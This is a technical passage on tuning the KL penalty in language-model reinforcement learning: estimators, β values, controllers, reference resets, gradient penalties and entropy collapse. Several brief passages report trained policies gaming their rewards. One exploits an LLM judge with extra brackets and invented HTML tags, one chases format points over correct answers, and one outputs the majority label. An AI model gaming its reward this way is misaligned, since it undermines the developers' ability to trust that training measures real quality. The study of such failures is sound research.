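In the first row, the policy samples B less often than the reference would. For B, k1 is −1.10, so subtracting it from the reward favors B and increases its probability. k3 is positive for both tokens, 0.90 for B and 0.03 for A, so subtracting it penalizes B more than A, although B is the token whose probability should increase.

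k3 in the loss, which is GRPO's choice, pulls in the right direction but with the wrong strength. It is much stronger than the true penalty when an option is vanishing and much weaker when the policy has moved onto something that the reference finds nearly impossible. The second weakness is worrying with a learned reward model, which is least reliable on such text. The apparent strength in the middle row is also deceptive. Nearly all of that 0.30 comes from the one sample in a thousand that contains B, and a run that never samples B won't feel it.

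Tang and Munos also showed that the optimal policy under a forward KL penalty is proportional to π_ref/(c − r), where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the earlier example with rewards 0, 1 and 2 and β = 0.2, this gives probabilities of about 0.06, 0.06 and 0.88, while the usual formula gives 0.0003, 0.02 and 0.98. A β tuned for k3 in the loss therefore gives a different target policy when used with k1 in the reward.

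Even the correct token-level gradient omits each token's effect on the tokens that follow, and so on how much divergence they add. The full gradient multiplies ∇ ln π for each token by the sum of log-ratios from that token to the end of the response. A k2 loss on each token uses only that token's log-ratio, whereas putting k1 in the reward and summing the penalty over the response includes the later ones too.

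Several recent methods correct the gradient of k3. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes a "k3+" estimator that reports the value of k3 but uses the gradient of k2. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) multiplies k3 by the ratio of the sample's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. Differentiating this ratio restores the missing part of the gradient. In the first row of the table, this adds the −0.08 in the last column to the 0.20, giving the correct 0.12. The ratio also corrects for samples from a slightly older policy, for which plain k2 and k3 both have biased gradients.

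### What the errors cost in real runs

Tang and Munos compared the gradients on three problems. In the first, which had 100 possible outputs, the correct gradient moved the policy close to the KL-regularized optimum, and more samples brought it closer. The k3 loss converged to the forward-KL optimum instead. In the second, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on math with a verifiable reward and β = 0.001. The k3 loss and the correct token-level gradient gave nearly the same reward at each KL. Differentiating k1 gave the least reward for a given KL at every β tested, as expected, because that penalty has no effect.

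Their last experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the KL between them. The starting KL was large, and the k3 loss did little to reduce it. The correct token-level gradient reduced the KL, and the full sequence-level gradient reduced it faster. The two directions of KL nearly agree for small divergences, so the choice of estimator seems to matter mainly in runs where the policy moves far from the reference.

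Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, found larger differences. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with a verifiable reward, using β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Their algorithm subtracts the mean reward of the other responses to the same prompt and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so these β values are in reward units.

| Estimator and placement | Training |
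|---|---|
| k1 in reward | Stable |
| k1 in loss | Unstable at several values of β |
| k3 in reward | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in loss | Stable |

The two failures fit the gradients above. Between the stable settings, k1 in the reward did better on every evaluation. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage for Qwen was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences.

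These figures compare runs at the same β, not the same KL. Lower β gave higher scores in both settings, and the k3-loss policies stayed closer to the starting model in forward KL. Some of k1's lead might therefore come from a weaker effective penalty. Shah and colleagues don't claim to have explained the difference. Tang and Munos plotted reward against KL and saw hardly any gap, which makes this explanation more plausible, though they used a much smaller β.

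The same two settings were stable when Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on an arithmetic puzzle with β = 0.005 and highly asynchronous sampling, which uses samples from older policies. Training was unstable with k1 in the loss, k3 in the reward or no penalty. In a separate on-policy run on code reasoning, no penalty worked best.

Choosing a KL estimator takes more care with diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) applies the estimators to whole responses, where the exponential in k3 can become very large. On the same kind of puzzle, a k1 run fluctuated and then collapsed midway through training, while a polynomial estimate without the exponential was stable and reached the highest reward.

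For ordinary models, k1 in the reward is the best-supported default, and k3 in the loss is an acceptable one for runs that stay near the reference policy. The other two combinations in the table have no evident use.

### Published values and library defaults

The table lists well-known values of β. Besides work already described, it includes Meta's Llama 2 chat models (2023), Tülu 3, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025), which DeepSeek trained to reason without supervised fine-tuning. In every row, β is the penalty per nat of KL, with the KL summed over the response. "Log odds" means that the reward keeps the reward model's original scale.

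| Run | Reward | β | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, summarization | Learned, variance 1 | 0.1 and 0.03 | Reward |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Learned, log odds | 0.05 | Reward |
| InstructGPT | Learned, log odds | 0.02 | Reward |
| Bai and colleagues | Learned, log odds | 0.001 | Reward |
| Llama 2, 7B and 13B | Learned, rescaled | 0.01 | Reward |
| Llama 2, 34B and 70B | Learned, rescaled | 0.005 | Reward |
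| DeepSeekMath | Learned, divided by s | 0.04 | Loss, k3 |
| Tülu 3, 8B | Verifiable, 10 if correct | 0.05 | Reward |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Verifiable, divided by s | 0.001 | Loss, k3 |

The same coefficient can be applied differently even within one organization. Ai2's open-instruct library now uses a static β of 0.05 directly in the loss, according to Lambert, whereas Tülu 3 used 0.05 in the reward. Published values also haven't fallen steadily over time, since ReviewGuard used 0.1 in 2026.

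Library defaults are a poor guide to choosing a coefficient, and they change between versions. In 2025 releases, the default β in the GRPO trainer of Hugging Face's TRL library went from 0.04 to 0, so upgrading could silently remove the penalty. TRL's PPO trainer used 0.05, and OpenRLHF used 0.01. The verl library set the coefficient to 0.001 for a penalty in either the reward or the loss, but both penalties were off unless the user enabled one. Anyone reproducing a run should check the configuration of the library version it used.

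The default placement of the KL term may also be wrong. Shah and colleagues list the settings that put the k1 estimator in the reward. In verl, `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward` must be true and `algorithm.kl_penalty` must be `"kl"`. In OpenRLHF, the user selects k1 and leaves the KL-loss option off. Prime-RL seems to have removed its KL loss.

### A first guess and a sweep

A first guess needs the reward's spread and a KL budget K. To measure the spread, sample several responses per prompt from the reference policy, compute the standard deviation of the rewards within each prompt, and average over prompts. Call the result σ. Under the bell-curve approximation the optimal policy's KL is σ²/(2β²), and setting this equal to K gives

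β = σ/√(2K)

With σ = 1, a budget of 10 nats gives β = 0.22, and a budget of 50 nats gives β = 0.10. If the code divides advantages by s and puts the KL in the loss, σ is already about 1 in the units in which β is applied, so the guess needs no further scaling.

This guess is usually too high for a real run, so it belongs at the top of the grid. The values 0.2, 0.06, 0.02, 0.006 and 0.002, each about a third of the previous one, cover the plausible range with few runs. Equal steps would waste runs, because lowering the coefficient from 0.20 to 0.18 barely changes the optimal policy, while a step of similar size from 0.02 to 0.002 changes it much more.

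The bell-curve formula doesn't apply to pass/fail rewards. Someone who still wants a penalty can choose β by limiting the penalty to a share of the reward at the expected KL. If a correct answer earns 1, the KL is typically 20 nats, and the penalty should be at most a tenth of the reward, then β can be at most 0.1/20 = 0.005. This only keeps the penalty from dominating the reward and doesn't determine which policy is best.

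Each value of β needs several seeds, because runs with the same β can end at quite different KL values. Three seeds for each of five values is fifteen full runs, which may take more compute than is available. In that case, one seed per value is enough to discard the values that barely move the policy or obviously ruin it, and the two or three that remain can be run with more seeds.

The sweep should produce a plot of held-out quality against KL per response, with a point for every saved checkpoint of every run. For a learned reward, the quality scores have to come from people or from a judge that the policy didn't train on. For a verifiable reward, quality can be measured by accuracy on new problems, together with tests of any older abilities that matter.

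If the curves for different β lie on top of each other, the penalty is acting like early stopping, and any value that ends near the best KL will do. If one curve is clearly higher at the same KL, its β has a further benefit. Comparing only the final checkpoints can't distinguish these cases. A win rate measured on 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring values of β may be noise. When two results differ by less than the noise, the one with lower KL is safer.

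### Why published values are so small

If σ were 1, the formula would put the optimum at a KL of 1,250 nats for InstructGPT's β of 0.02 and 500,000 nats for the 0.001 of Bai and colleagues. Nobody wants a policy that far from the reference, and the formula breaks down well before those distances. These coefficients are still reasonable because the runs stop long before they reach the optimum.

An idealized run shows how β and training length act together. Suppose that each small update multiplies every response's probability by exp(η · (r − β · ln(π/π_ref))) and renormalizes, where η is a step size. With bell-curve rewards and σ = 1, the policy after total training time T (the number of updates times η) has

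KL = ½ · ((1 − e^(−βT))/β)²

Without a penalty, the KL is T²/2, which agrees with the quadratic growth Gao and colleagues saw in their unpenalized runs. The table uses two run lengths, one just long enough to reach 10 nats at β = 0 and one ten times as long.

| β | KL after the short run | KL after the long run | KL at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 0.02 | 9.2 | 437 | 1,250 |
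| 0.1 | 6.5 | 49 | 50 |
| 0.22 | 4.0 | 10 | 10 |

In the short training run, a β of 0.02 has little effect, and almost all of the limit on KL comes from the length of training. The theoretical value of 0.22 would stop the policy at 4 nats, well below the budget. In the long training run, 0.22 is the only value in the table that keeps KL within the budget.

Real training doesn't follow this equation closely, but the practical consequences should hold. A published β was used with a particular learning rate and number of steps, and copying it into a run three times as long can produce a much larger KL. A sweep of short runs will favour a β that is too small for the full-length run. Sweeping at the intended length is better, or at least continuing the two best candidates to full length before choosing.

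### Trying other values without retraining

Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, found a way to approximate other values of β from a single trained model. The method follows from the formula for the optimal policy. If π_β is the optimum for β, then π_β/π_ref is proportional to exp(r/β). Raising this ratio to a power λ gives exp(λr/β), which is the factor for a coefficient of β/λ. Therefore

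π_(β/λ) ∝ π_ref^(1−λ) · π_β^λ

The combined policy equals the reference policy at λ = 0 and the trained policy at λ = 1. Setting λ = 0.5 approximates training with twice the β, and λ = 2 approximates training with half the β. In the three-response example, the optimal policy for β = 0.5 assigns the responses probabilities of 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66. Combining it with the reference at λ = 0.5 gives 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, which is exactly the optimum for β = 1.

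There are too many possible responses to calculate this for each one, so the method works token by token. At each position it runs both models, adds (1 − λ) times the reference's raw scores to λ times the trained model's, and samples from the resulting distribution. This is an approximation, because the exact probability of a token also depends on the probabilities both models assign to everything that could follow it. Generation takes two forward passes per token instead of one.

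The method can replace much of a sweep. A developer trains once at a moderate β, generates held-out responses at several values of λ, and scores them. If λ = 0.5 gives the best quality after training at β = 0.05, the next run should use a β of about 0.1. This conversion assumes that the trained model is close to its optimum, which is not true after a short run, so λ is better treated as a way to adjust the mix of the two models than as an exact conversion of β. Values of λ above 1 are especially suspect because they extrapolate beyond the trained model and exaggerate the reward model's errors along with its preferences. Before a long run, it is worth training once at the chosen β to check that the resulting KL and quality match those of the mixture.

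## Holding the coefficient fixed or changing it during a run

Runs with the same β can end at different KL values, which makes the resulting models hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target KL and used a controller to adjust β to reach it. Other developers lower β on a schedule, or keep it constant and periodically replace the reference policy.

### Controllers that aim at a target KL

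The controller that Ziegler and colleagues used first computes the relative error

e = (KL − target)/target

and limits it to the range from −0.2 to 0.2. It then sets

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

One experiment with simulated labels used a target of 8 nats. At a KL of 16 nats, the error is 1, which the limit reduces to 0.2, so β grows by 2% per update. At that rate, β doubles in 35 updates. A KL of 80 nats would give the same 2% growth.

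The limit prevents one noisy KL estimate from changing β much, but it makes the controller slow. Doubling β takes 35 updates, which is a small part of the nearly 2,000 batches in the style runs by Ziegler and colleagues but more than a tenth of a 300-batch run. Raising β tenfold would take 116 updates.

In some code, the gain also depends on the batch size. TRL's version of this controller set the gain to the number of samples in the batch divided by a horizon, which was 10,000 by default. A batch of 1,024 gives a gain of about 0.1, but a batch of 64 gives 0.0064, at which doubling β takes about 540 updates.

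Schulman and colleagues had used a coarser rule in the variant of PPO that penalizes the divergence between successive policies. The rule doubles β when the KL is more than 1.5 times the target and halves β when the KL is below the target divided by 1.5. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona, 2025) applies a similar rule to the KL from the reference policy. It multiplies β by 1.5 when the KL is more than 20% above its target, divides β by 1.5 when the KL is more than 20% below it, and keeps β between 0.02 and 0.15.

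| Rule | β rises when KL exceeds | Largest increase per update | Updates to go from 0.02 to 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | the target | 2% | 102 |
| Schulman and colleagues | 1.5 × the target | 100% | 3 |
| Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona | 1.2 × the target | 50% | 5 |

A rule that can move the coefficient across its whole range in five updates may jump between the limits when the KL estimate is noisy. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona used a KL target of 0.03, which is so small that it is probably a per-token average.

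They trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on tasks such as finding evidence for scientific claims, using GRPO. The reward combined correctness with scores for faithful reasoning, use of the source text and format. They described the controller as a way to prevent reward hacking, but they didn't compare it with a fixed β. A KL target limits only how far the policy moves, and another of their results suggests that this offers limited protection. When they removed the faithfulness score from the reward, the smaller model's accuracy at detecting evidence rose from 71.0% to 99.5%, while its F1 score, which also depends on performance on the rare labels, fell from 43.2 to 33.3. Since 98% of the test examples had the same label, the policy had probably learned to give that label almost every time.

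### How controllers fail

Ziegler and colleagues' rule changes β by a percentage based on the error at each update, so the current β reflects the sum of all past errors. This is integral control, which tends to overshoot, although they called the rule a proportional controller in log space. Every run starts with a KL of zero, so the controller cuts β from the first update, long before the policy could have reached the target.

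The idealized run from the previous section shows how large the effect can be. Suppose rewards follow a bell curve with σ = 1 and the policy would reach 10 nats in 200 updates without a penalty. Suppose also that the controller has a target of 10 nats and starts at β = 0.05.

| Update | KL (nats) | β |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 180 | 8 | 0.001 |
| 450 | 40 | 0.11 |
| 560 | 12 | 0.93 |
| 620 | 4 | 0.34 |

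By the time the KL nears its target of 10 nats, β is too small to have any effect, and the KL climbs to four times the target before β has grown enough to stop it. β keeps growing while the KL is above the target, reaching about four times the 0.22 that would hold the KL at 10 nats, and the KL then drops well below the target. With a fixed β of 0.22, the KL would have approached 10 nats without overshooting.

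Real runs will produce different numbers, but the cause of the overshoot isn't specific to this example. A lower limit on β reduces the overshoot. In this example, a limit of 0.1 lowers the peak KL from 40 nats to about 12. Another option is to hold β fixed until the KL first comes near the target. Lambert mentions that later work on constrained reinforcement learning used full PID controllers, which also respond to the current error and how fast it is changing. The extra terms can damp the swings, but they add two more gains to tune.

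In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023) report a PPO run in which the reward rose at first and then began to fall midway through training. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, using Ziegler and colleagues' controller with an initial β of 0.05. They attribute the fall to the policy moving so far from the reference that the penalty dominated the reward. A controller makes this more likely because the penalty is β times the KL, and both grow when the KL stays above its target. At β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.3 for a KL of 6 nats and 3 for 60 nats. If the controller has doubled β by the time the KL reaches 60 nats, the penalty is 6.

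The evidence against the controller itself is weak, though. The comparison used one seed, and its other run had no KL penalty, so it can't show whether a fixed β would have avoided the fall. The run without a penalty reached a higher reward at a much higher KL. Zhu and colleagues also saw instability in PPO without the controller and found PPO more stable with larger models.

Their alternative to PPO keeps its coefficient λ constant. It uses a squared-error loss to train each token's log-probability towards the reference model's log-probability plus the token's advantage divided by λ. In most of their experiments, this method earned more reward than PPO at a similar or lower KL, although PPO controlled the KL slightly better for a 6-billion-parameter model.

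### Why much code returned to a fixed β

According to Lambert, developers have gone back to a small fixed β, or dropped the KL term in many recipes with verifiable rewards. TRL's developers deleted its adaptive controller when they rewrote the library. Lambert doesn't say why developers made this change, but there are several plausible reasons.

A controller replaces a single setting with a target, a gain, an initial β and perhaps limits. It also makes training curves harder to read, because the penalized reward can fall when β rises even if the policy hasn't changed.

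As reasoning gets longer, a controller that targets KL per response can raise β even if the KL per token stays the same. For example, if the policy diverges by 0.02 nats per token and its responses grow from 500 to 5,000 tokens, the KL per response rises from 10 to 100 nats. A controller with a target of 10 nats would keep raising β until the policy wrote shorter responses or diverged by only 0.002 nats per token. A per-token target avoids this but lets the total KL grow with length.

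### Lowering β on a schedule

A planned decay lowers β at fixed steps, regardless of the KL. One schedule divides training into rounds of equal length and uses β/i in round i. If β is 0.3, the coefficient is 0.3 in the first round, 0.15 in the second and 0.1 in the third. The reference policy stays the same throughout. Each reduction moves the target policy further from the reference, and the logged KL starts to climb again without a sudden jump.

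The argument for decaying β is that a run with a constant β eventually stops improving, because any further gain in reward would be smaller than the KL penalty it adds. Lowering β lets the policy keep improving. With a learned reward model this is also risky, because the penalty weakens just as the policy reaches text that is less well covered by the reward model's training data.

A decay schedule doesn't respond to the KL, so it can't cause the oscillations that a controller can, but it also can't correct for differences between seeds. A schedule that suits one run length may decay too fast or too slowly for another.

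### Resetting the reference

A reference reset leaves β alone and changes what the penalty measures:

1. Train for a number of steps with the usual penalty.
2. Copy the current policy's weights into the reference.
3. Continue training with the same β. The penalty now starts from zero.
4. Repeat.

At step 2 the logged KL drops to zero although the policy hasn't changed. Over a whole run the KL curve has a sawtooth shape, and its height no longer shows how far the policy is from the original model.

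The difference can be large. If every round reaches its optimum, resetting the reference policy each round at a constant β gives the same policy after round i as keeping the original reference and lowering the coefficient to β/i. The table gives the KL for normally distributed rewards with σ = 1 and an initial β of 0.3.

| Round | β with decay | Logged KL with decay | Logged KL with resets | KL from original with resets |
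|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 22 | 5.6 | 22 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 50 | 5.6 | 50 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 139 | 5.6 | 139 |

When the reference model is reset during training, the logged KL never exceeds 5.6 nats, but the policy ends 139 nats from the original model. The five peaks in the logged KL add up to only 28 nats. Keeping to a KL budget therefore requires saving a copy of the original model and measuring each checkpoint against it.

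A reset also carries the current policy's faults into the new reference. If the policy has learned to exploit the reward model, the penalty will then discourage it from unlearning that behavior, so evaluating a checkpoint before using it as the reference is sensible.

*ProRL* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code and other tasks with verifiable rewards. When progress stalled, it reset the reference to a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimizer. The stated reason was that the KL term comes to dominate the training signal in a long run. The recipe also included varied tasks and several features of DAPO, so its success doesn't show how much the resets contributed.

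### A comparison of fixed β, decay and resets

If the only benefit of resets were to stop the penalty from dominating, a smaller or decaying β should work as well. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tests this on summarizing Reddit posts. The researchers had an 8-billion-parameter reward model, the gold judge, label about 278,000 pairs of summaries. They trained proxy reward models on those labels and optimized four policies with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

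Runs with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model used fixed values of β from 0.03 to 0.08, or from 0.2 to 0.4 if they reset the reference policy every 200 steps. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's summary to the dataset's reference summary.

| Model | Before RL | Fixed β | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
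| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets gave a large improvement for three models and none for the fourth. With Pythia 1B, the β/i schedule did notably better than a fixed β but worse than resets. The researchers suggest that a reset keeps the policy near the good region it found in the previous round, while a lower β lets it move away.

They also propose a broader explanation based on the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the reward responds to small changes in the weights. After each reset, the gradient norm jumped and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward had levelled off, the gradient norm fell, and so did the reward model's error on the policy's current samples. The next round therefore started with a reward model that was more accurate on the policy's output. This explanation suggests continuing to train for a while after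 the reward stops rising, whereas ProRL's developers treated a stall as the signal to reset. The researchers chose 200 steps per round to balance the benefit of longer training against the computation it requires.

The choice of KL estimator may confound this comparison. The researchers put TRL's standard KL estimate, k3, in the loss, and its gradient is too weak when the policy has moved to text that is very unlikely under the reference. Resets keep the policy close to its current reference, where k3 is more accurate, so some of the advantage of resets over a fixed β might disappear with k1 in the reward. The exact equivalence between k rounds at β and one round at β/k also assumes the correct KL gradient.

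Resets had a much smaller effect in the second set of experiments, which used general instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset and GPT-4.1 nano as the judge. The researchers repeated the whole pipeline, including the supervised fine-tuning and the reward model, three times for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The win rates were 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5% with a tuned fixed β, and 22.3%, 27.1% and 42.4% with resets. The averages are almost equal, and the differences between repetitions are far larger than those between methods.

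Resetting the reference in DPO made little difference on the summarization task. It raised the win rate by one or two percentage points for the Qwen models and lowered it by a similar or smaller amount for the Pythia models. The researchers speculate that the effect was small because DPO has no separate reward model to exploit.

### Penalizing the gradient instead of the KL

If a smaller gradient norm explains the benefit of resets, training could penalize it directly. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* replaces the KL term with a penalty on the squared gradient norm:

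maximize E[r] − γ · ‖∇E[r]‖²

where γ is the strength of the penalty. Computing the gradient of a gradient norm exactly would be expensive, so the method approximates it. It computes the ordinary gradient of the loss, moves the weights a tiny step along it, and computes the gradient again on the same samples. The difference between the two gradients, divided by the step size, shows how to change the weights to make the gradient smaller. In the mathematics runs this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the samples took 7.4 seconds.

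The theory behind the method concerns pairs of similar responses. Suppose that the true rewards of two such responses can differ by at most m. If the proxy rewards of a pair differ by more than some larger number K, the proxy must be wrong about that pair. When a fraction p of the policy's pairs have this fault, the reward model's loss exceeds the best possible loss by at least

2 · p · (σ(K) − σ(m))²

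where σ is the logistic function. With K = 2, m = 0.5 and p = 0.1, the excess is at least 0.013. Flat maxima, which a gradient penalty favours, make such pairs less likely.

The table gives win rates for AlpacaFarm and accuracy for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Either a program or a 1.5-billion-parameter language model scored the GSM8K answers for correctness. All the models are from the Qwen 2.5 family.

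| Task and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Resets | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K with program, 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | – | 56.2% |
| GSM8K with program, 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | – | 75.7% |
| GSM8K with model as judge, 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | – | 41.0% |
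| GSM8K with model as judge, 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | – | 67.8% |

The gradient penalty did best in every row. The gap was largest when a language model judged the answers, even though the judge was given the correct solution. Without a penalty, the 0.5B policy learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The program-checked reward also had a weakness. It gave up to 3 points for format and only 2 for a correct answer, and the unpenalized policy concentrated on format.

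These results also support keeping some constraint on the policy when a model acts as judge, and dropping the KL penalty when a program checks the answers. They are less useful for measuring how much better a gradient penalty is than a KL penalty, because the researchers tuned both on AlpacaFarm but used a single β of 0.05 on GSM8K. That value may well have been too large for the smaller model, which did better with no penalty.

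The gradient penalty did less well in an additional experiment in the paper, on summarization. In one-seed tests of how to implement it, Pythia 1B reached a win rate of at most 58.4%, compared with 62.2% for a tuned KL penalty and 78.1% for resets in the main comparison. The runs may have differed in length or other settings, and the main summarization results don't include the gradient penalty, so the paper doesn't settle which method is better on that task. The win rate in those tests varied between 47.6% and 58.4% as γ changed, so γ needs tuning just as β does.

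The theory assumes that responses are points in a continuous space with Gaussian noise, which doesn't describe text. It also assumes that similar responses deserve similar rewards, but in mathematics, changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. The researchers warn that a gradient penalty might lead the policy to a flat maximum of the proxy reward that is still wrong, in which case a small gradient norm would be falsely reassuring. They didn't observe this, but their largest policy had only 3 billion parameters.

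### Adjusting β for each example in DPO

A DPO run can also use a different β for each preference pair. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) introduced a method for this called ε-DPO. For each pair, it approximates how strongly the policy would favour the preferred response if training had used a slightly smaller or larger β. The approximation mixes the outputs of the policy and the reference, as decoding-time realignment does, so it needs no extra passes through either model. If a smaller β would strengthen the preference and a larger one would weaken it, the method uses the smaller β for that pair. In the opposite case it uses the larger one, and otherwise it leaves β unchanged. Apart from the error introduced by mixing token by token, this is equivalent to checking whether the policy already favours the preferred response more than the reference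 does. The method lets the policy diverge more on pairs where it does, and less on the others. It treats every label as correct, so if the policy has started to fit a mislabelled pair, the method lets it fit that pair more closely.

### What speaks for each option

A fixed β with early stopping is the best choice for most first runs because it is the easiest option to understand and reproduce. The reference model and the objective stay the same, so a change in the curves reflects a change in the policy. But someone has to score checkpoints for quality, and different seeds may need to stop at different steps.

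A KL target is most useful for comparisons, which is why Ziegler and colleagues introduced it. Someone testing two reward models can hold the policies trained on them near the same KL and compare the quality of their responses. The controller that adjusts β should keep it above a lower limit. It should respond slowly enough to average out noise in the KL estimate, but quickly enough to reach the target well before the run ends.

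Decaying β suits a run that has levelled off when independent evaluations suggest it could still improve. Decay requires no extra resources, and a developer can undo a reduction by returning to the last checkpoint before it. Lowering β by hand after checking the evaluations is probably safer than following a schedule fixed in advance.

Resetting the reference model gave the best results on one summarization task with a learned reward model, but not on AlpacaFarm. In very long runs with verifiable rewards, resets let the policy keep learning while the KL penalty still discourages sudden changes. They are a poor choice when the original model's behaviour must be preserved, because after a few rounds the objective no longer includes that model.

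## Why policy entropy falls during training and what that costs

Policy entropy usually falls during reinforcement learning, even when the reward is unrelated to certainty. This happens mainly because responses the policy already favours tend to score well, so training makes them even more likely. For an idealized update, a short formula gives the size of the fall and the conditions under which entropy rises instead.

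### The covariance rule

Take one position in a response, where the policy gives token a the probability π(a). An idealized update, the natural policy gradient, multiplies each probability by exp(η · A(a)) and renormalizes. Here A is the advantage, which averages zero under the policy, and η is the step size. For a small step, π(a) changes by η · π(a) · A(a). These changes add up to zero, so the change in entropy is

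ΔH ≈ −Σ Δπ(a) · ln π(a) = −η · Cov(ln π, A)

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule to explain entropy collapse and credits the rule's derivation to earlier work by Liu.

Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and only the common one earns a reward of 1. The covariance is 0.9 · 0.1 · (ln 0.9 − ln 0.1) = 0.198, so entropy falls by 0.198 nats per unit of step size. A step of 0.1 takes it from 0.325 to about 0.306. If only the rare token earns the reward, the covariance changes sign and entropy rises at the same rate. Penalties have the opposite effects:

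| Token | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Rare | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) puts the boundary between common and rare at roughly π = e^(−H), which is 0.72 in this example.

The rise from rewarding a rare token is temporary. Once its probability passes 0.5 it is the common token, and rewarding it further drives entropy towards zero. Training also creates the positive covariance by itself, since every update adds η · A to the log-probabilities and so makes them more correlated with the reward. (The same covariance determines how entropy at the optimum changes with β.)

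A KL penalty slows the fall in entropy. If the reference policy gives the two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the current policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the penalty favours the rare token by 1.35 · β. Entropy then falls at a rate of 0.198 · (1 − 1.35 · β), which is 0.171 at β = 0.1 and reaches zero at β = 0.74. At β = 0.001, a common value for training with verifiable rewards, the penalty makes almost no difference until the policy has moved much further from the reference.

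### Ordinary gradients and shared parameters

Language-model training uses ordinary gradients, which change each token's raw score by η · π(a) · A(a) instead of η · A(a). The rule becomes

ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(ln π, π · A)

and *CE-GPPO* (2025) derives it step by step. In the two-token example the directions stay the same, but the rate drops from 0.198 to 0.036. The difference grows as the policy becomes more certain. At probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the natural gradient lowers entropy at a rate of 0.045 and the ordinary gradient at 0.0009. Ordinary gradients therefore slow the last part of a collapse, but they make recovery equally slow if the rare token turns out to be the right one.

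Both versions assume that every token in every context has its own parameter. In a neural network, an update for one token also changes others. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, derive a version without this assumption:

ΔH ≈ −η · E[ A(a) · L(a′) · u(a)ᵀu(a′) ]

Here a and a′ are two independent draws from the policy, L is a token's log-probability minus the average, and u is the gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to the weights. The product u(a)ᵀu(a′) measures how much an update that raises one token's log-probability also raises the other's. If a rare token and a common token have similar gradients, rewarding the rare one could make both more likely, and entropy might not increase.

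Updates also affect entropy in other contexts. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that entropy on the prompts fell along with entropy on the responses, and fell faster for prompts from the training domain than for others.

Despite these simplifications, the rule fit a real run well when Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a verifiable reward and one update per batch, treating each response as a single action. The covariance closely followed the rate at which entropy fell and stayed positive throughout training. It was larger on prompts that the policy usually answered correctly, where its most likely responses were also correct.

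They also computed the product of centred log-probability and centred advantage for each token in the first step. The average was only 0.003, but the top half of tokens averaged 0.152, so the bottom half averaged about −0.146. The downward drift in entropy is therefore a small difference between two large opposing effects. The top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65, so a change that affects very few tokens can alter the whole entropy curve.

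### The fit between entropy and accuracy

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families, on mathematics and code. They used verifiable rewards and, by default, a KL coefficient of zero. Entropy fell sharply at first and then kept falling towards zero, while accuracy on held-out problems rose sharply and then levelled off. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, 94% of the drop and 93% of the gain had occurred.

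In each run, validation accuracy R followed entropy H closely:

R = −a · exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data, and are unrelated to the constants in the overoptimization curve. When entropy reaches zero, exp(H) is 1, so the formula implies a maximum accuracy of b − a. With illustrative values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, accuracy is 34% at 0.6 nats, 48% at 0.1 nats and 50% at zero. A run that has reached 0.1 nats could therefore gain only two more percentage points.

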